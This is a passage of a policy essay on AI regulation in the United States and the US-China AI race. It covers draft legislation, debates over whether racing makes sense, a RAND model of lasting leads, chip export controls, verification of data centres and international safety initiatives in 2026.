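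In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it would have required too little of the company. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted it was better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law.

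Anthropic said the wording on state law was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and states should be free to go further in most areas. Critics had changed the company's public position without any rival changing course, though a public position is much easier to change than a training schedule.

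### The new Congress

Lawmakers wanted much more than Amodei did, and responded to his September essay by calling for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. The people who want AI to slow down therefore include executives who want a predictable rule and legislators who want to stop part of the industry altogether. The coalition behind the Ten Hours Act was just as mixed, but its members agreed on a single number to demand, which AI's critics have not yet done.

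They will soon have a more sympathetic Congress. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few contests, most of them local. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety did well, and Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely.

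A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. When reporters asked in September about slowing AI down, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and he meant to keep the lead.

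## The United States and China

Trump cited China as his reason for refusing to slow AI development. An American law could make every American company wait, but it couldn't bind Chinese companies, and no court has authority over both countries. Many people in Washington conclude that the United States has to develop AI as fast as it can. That follows only if China is racing too, and if whichever country came second would lose something it could never recover.

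### How the race reached Washington

In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, describes how American companies used the plan. The same year, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Companies that sold AI to the military gave similar warnings. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion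 in 2024.

Some officials under President Biden came to believe that artificial general intelligence was near, might arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first permanent dominance. In October 2022 the administration cut China off from the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Officials told Axios privately that every move aimed "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Both people who feared AI and people who sold it helped make this case. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research groups that influenced the policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

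Trump used the same race to justify a very different policy. He revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In July 2025 the White House published an action plan, "Winning the Race", which opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It proposed fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American technology. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that artificial general intelligence was close, so they measured victory by sales. For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". On that view it made sense to sell China some chips. National security experts were angry when the administration let Nvidia resume selling one model of chip there, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

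Rivalry with China made two US administrations want to win, but it didn't determine how they tried to. One tried to keep chips from China, while the other allowed companies to sell them there.

The race also gave AI companies and their investors a convenient argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the action plan, including when it asked for looser copyright rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, calls this outlook "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. Companies can benefit from this argument even if the race is real.

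### Whether China is racing

China's most detailed AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It is mainly about using AI in ordinary industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a cautious line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer also points out that the government has not gathered China's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require. Zhipu AI, one of the main Chinese developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

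Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race between the United States and China largely a fiction. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the real race to artificial general intelligence is among mostly American companies. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) argues instead that there are two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the superpowers.

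The evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is good but not conclusive. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence. American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, so its low spending on them may reflect those controls more than its priorities. Published plans are also poor evidence about secret programmes, as Soviet work on biological weapons showed. But the best Chinese models are open for anyone to download, including Americans, which would be surprising if the Chinese government expected AI to decide which country dominates the world.

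### The case for racing

The strongest case for racing comes from people who think AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake", because a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever. He also argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country that is well ahead can give up part of its lead to spend more time on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In 2024 he proposed that democracies keep their lead by restricting rivals' access to chips, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that side with them.

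The argument depends on the leading country being willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (an imperfect match between an AI system's goals and those of the people responsible for it). A government that believes this will not slow down for safety, however far ahead it is.

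*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then either frighten China into accepting American rules or disarm it without unbearable harm. If superintelligence can keep a dictator in power for ever, an American monopoly on it could also keep an American dictator in power.

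They also list three dangers of racing. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, for example over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Or people might lose control of the AI, in which case it would hardly matter which country built it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres today, when superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to most politicians. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

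### When a lead lasts

Aschenbrenner's case is strongest if being first brings a permanent advantage. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) used a model to try to establish when it would. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

Each gap would close on its own as the follower copies and invests, but each can also widen the other. Better AI spreads through an economy faster, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. In the simplest version, where hardware is plentiful, the gap in quality closes on its own at a yearly rate *a*, and the gap in use at a yearly rate *b*. A lead in use adds to the lead in quality with strength β, and a lead in quality adds to the lead in use with strength ρ. The follower catches up if *a* × *b*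 is greater than β × ρ, and falls further and further behind if it is smaller.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, eventually doubles about every seven years.

Scarce hardware changes this in two ways. It keeps the leader from running its AI everywhere it would like to. But the leader is richer and can buy more hardware, which lets it use more AI, improve it faster and get richer still.

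If AI becomes good enough at AI research, the gap in quality can widen by itself. In that case *a* is negative, so *a* × *b* is negative, and the follower can't catch up however weak the other effects are.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 20 per cent of the runs. In about half, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which means growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. AI improved itself in 96 per cent of the runs with these extreme gaps. A longer head start made such gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, they appeared in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent with a two-year one. But the length of the head start hardly changed how often the lead faded.

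These percentages are shares of random draws, not probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 62 per cent of the runs, and a positive rate guarantees that the lead grows. Much of the result therefore depends on the range Sytsma chose, and someone who doubts that AI can improve itself so strongly should expect leads to fade far more often. The model also assumes that AI can do all human work and stays under its owners' control, so it leaves out the danger that most worries Rendall and colleagues.

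Sytsma then asked whether a follower could still stop a leader already five times as rich. The follower could obstruct the leader's supplies of chips and other hardware (denial) or keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets (containment). The table shows how often each strategy prevented a hundredfold gap.

| What the follower does | If AI improves itself | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
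| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Moderate denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference between the columns is large. In reality, the leader is denying chips to its rival, since the United States is ahead and restricts China's access to them. In the model, this widens the gap.

### Why leads usually fade

When GPT-4 was new, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that AI would spread between countries as most technologies do. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity today. Cars and computers spread in the same way. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. A country two years behind in AI just has somewhat worse AI, as a country without stealth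 bombers has somewhat worse planes.

Alexander makes an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which AI redesigns itself. Nobody would then have time to check that each new version was still safe, so anyone who expects a sudden takeoff should worry about alignment first. Alexander objects to people who call AI an ordinary technology when someone mentions safety, but a race for world power when someone proposes a delay.

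Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that a leader's progress often helps its rivals advance too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. The release still showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also train their models on the answers of better ones. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

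AI models spread easily, but some technologies, including the chips those models run on, spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because they have expensive factories and skills that nobody has written down.

Arbel and Tokson accept that AI able to improve itself might give a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the improvement. That expectation is now the weakest part of their case. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress makes a lasting lead harder to dismiss than it was when Alexander wrote, though it does not prove that the gains will compound. A lasting lead depends on whether the leader can build on improvements faster than rivals can copy them.

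A temporary lead can do great harm. Steam engines eventually spread to every rich country, but Japan had no steam warships in 1853, when Commodore Perry arrived with his. Japan was decades behind, though, while the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are competing and asks whether dropping safety rules would help either of them. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country that drops safety rules to gain one makes a lasting sacrifice for a few months' advantage. It also has to live with the dangerous systems that both countries then release. Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation, though much of the research on this concerns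 environmental regulation, where companies had years to adapt.

### Two years behind in hardware

The United States has its clearest lead in hardware. In 2025, it had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China had 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. It has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to the research group Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would give Colossus 2 the equivalent of well over a million.

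The world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, so by this measure Horinger is a little over two years behind. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since then. It expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same pace, Horinger will fall from 7 per cent of the largest site's capacity to about 3 per cent by then.

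China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei. This memory feeds data to an AI chip and is the scarcest part. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its chips provide roughly 200 times as much computing power in total. Epoch expects the gap in memory to narrow to 11 times by 2028 but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave a hundredfold gap in total computing power.

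Chinese companies have kept their models within months of the American ones despite American rules restricting chip exports. They did this by copying and by making better use of the chips they could get. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its best-known models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with those rules. Chinese companies also legally rented Nvidia's best chips in other countries' data centres.

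### Export controls

In November 2026 the United States moved to stop companies with headquarters in China from renting advanced American chips. Data centres anywhere now need a licence to use the chips if they provide "significant" computing power to these companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipping the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

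Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely. The final effect will depend on how officials interpret "significant" and how many licences they grant. They have been inconsistent so far. The same administration had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China on certain conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

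Over a longer period, the controls may help China's chip industry. In a Kent Clark Center poll, 63 per cent of economists, weighted by confidence, agreed that American controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry within ten years, and 4 per cent disagreed. One respondent, Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale, said her own research had convinced her that past controls slowed China down. Both could be true, since companies that can't buy foreign chips have a reason to pay for worse domestic ones until those improve. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips already handled a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models.

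China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026, in a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licences. The draft would leave most Chinese AI free to spread, but it brings China closer to treating AI as a strategic secret. Rendall and colleagues had counted the lack of such secrecy as a sign that the two countries were not yet in a nuclear-style race.

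Controls like the American ones could make caution easier. If Moonshot and its Chinese competitors take twice as long over each release, American companies could spend some of the extra months on safety without falling behind China. But the leading American companies are often only weeks apart, so one that slowed down alone would lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. A law that bound all of them could let them use the country's lead for safety, though Trump has cited that lead as a reason not to have such a law.

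The controls also give China reasons for suspicion. The Commerce Department's export office announced the November rule as a measure to protect "American Super Intelligence Technology" (BIS 2026). A Chinese official could reasonably take that as confirmation that the United States is racing for superintelligence. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised to talk about nuclear risks. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps look like threats to the other. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

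Signs of this have already appeared in China's own debate. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its action plan. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### Inspecting chips and data centres

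An agreement to slow down would need verification, and large data centres are a promising place to start. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's computing power without going inside, mainly from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. Neither country could easily hide something the size of Colossus 2. But satellite images can't show whether a centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would also need access to the computers or to trustworthy records of what the computers had done.

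Chips could keep such records themselves or report their location, but both countries would have to trust the chips. In 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged hidden capability in chips it sold to China. Nvidia denied it existed. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) argued that the truth of the accusation mattered less than the signal it sent, and expected China to push harder to develop its own chips. The more China relies on Huawei, the less an American monitoring device can reveal, and the United States would have little reason to trust a device built by Huawei. The two countries could design one together, but export controls forbid much of the cooperation this would require.

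Verification through hardware also gets weaker with time. Sytsma cites an estimate that better software halves the computing power needed for a given result about every six months. At that rate, a model that needs a million chips today would need about a thousand in five years, and inspectors can't count every cluster of a thousand chips. That rate may not last five years, since researchers need a lot of computing power to find those improvements. But limits on data centres would probably delay development by years rather than halt it permanently. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence will eventually be possible on widely available hardware.

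They see more hope in sharing safety research, which would not require inspections. No government wants a rival to lose control of its AI. For much the same reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would not slow anyone's AI development, though, and companies may be reluctant to give away methods that also make their products more reliable.

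### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text had no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

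OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, so it reaches a large part of the industry even without the American government. But a company can drop a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February. The countries that signed also have little to offer or threaten those that didn't. The Montreal Protocol could pressure outsiders because its members made up most of the market for CFCs. An equivalent agreement on computing power would be impossible without the United States and of limited use without China.

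Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Unlike the Paris Call, the United Nations includes both the United States and China. But Guterres can't make governments negotiate, and either country could veto any Security Council attempt to enforce a framework against it.

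The American government has so far shown little interest in sharing control. When Senator Bernie Sanders, alongside two Chinese scientists, called for international cooperation on AI regulation in 2026, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, replied that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard. Yet the Wall Street Journal reported at about the same time that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Such talks could begin with sharing safety research or reporting accidents, which require less trust than inspections. A treaty within Guterres's year would be very quick by diplomatic standards, but the record for the largest data centre will more than triple in that time if it keeps doubling every seven months.
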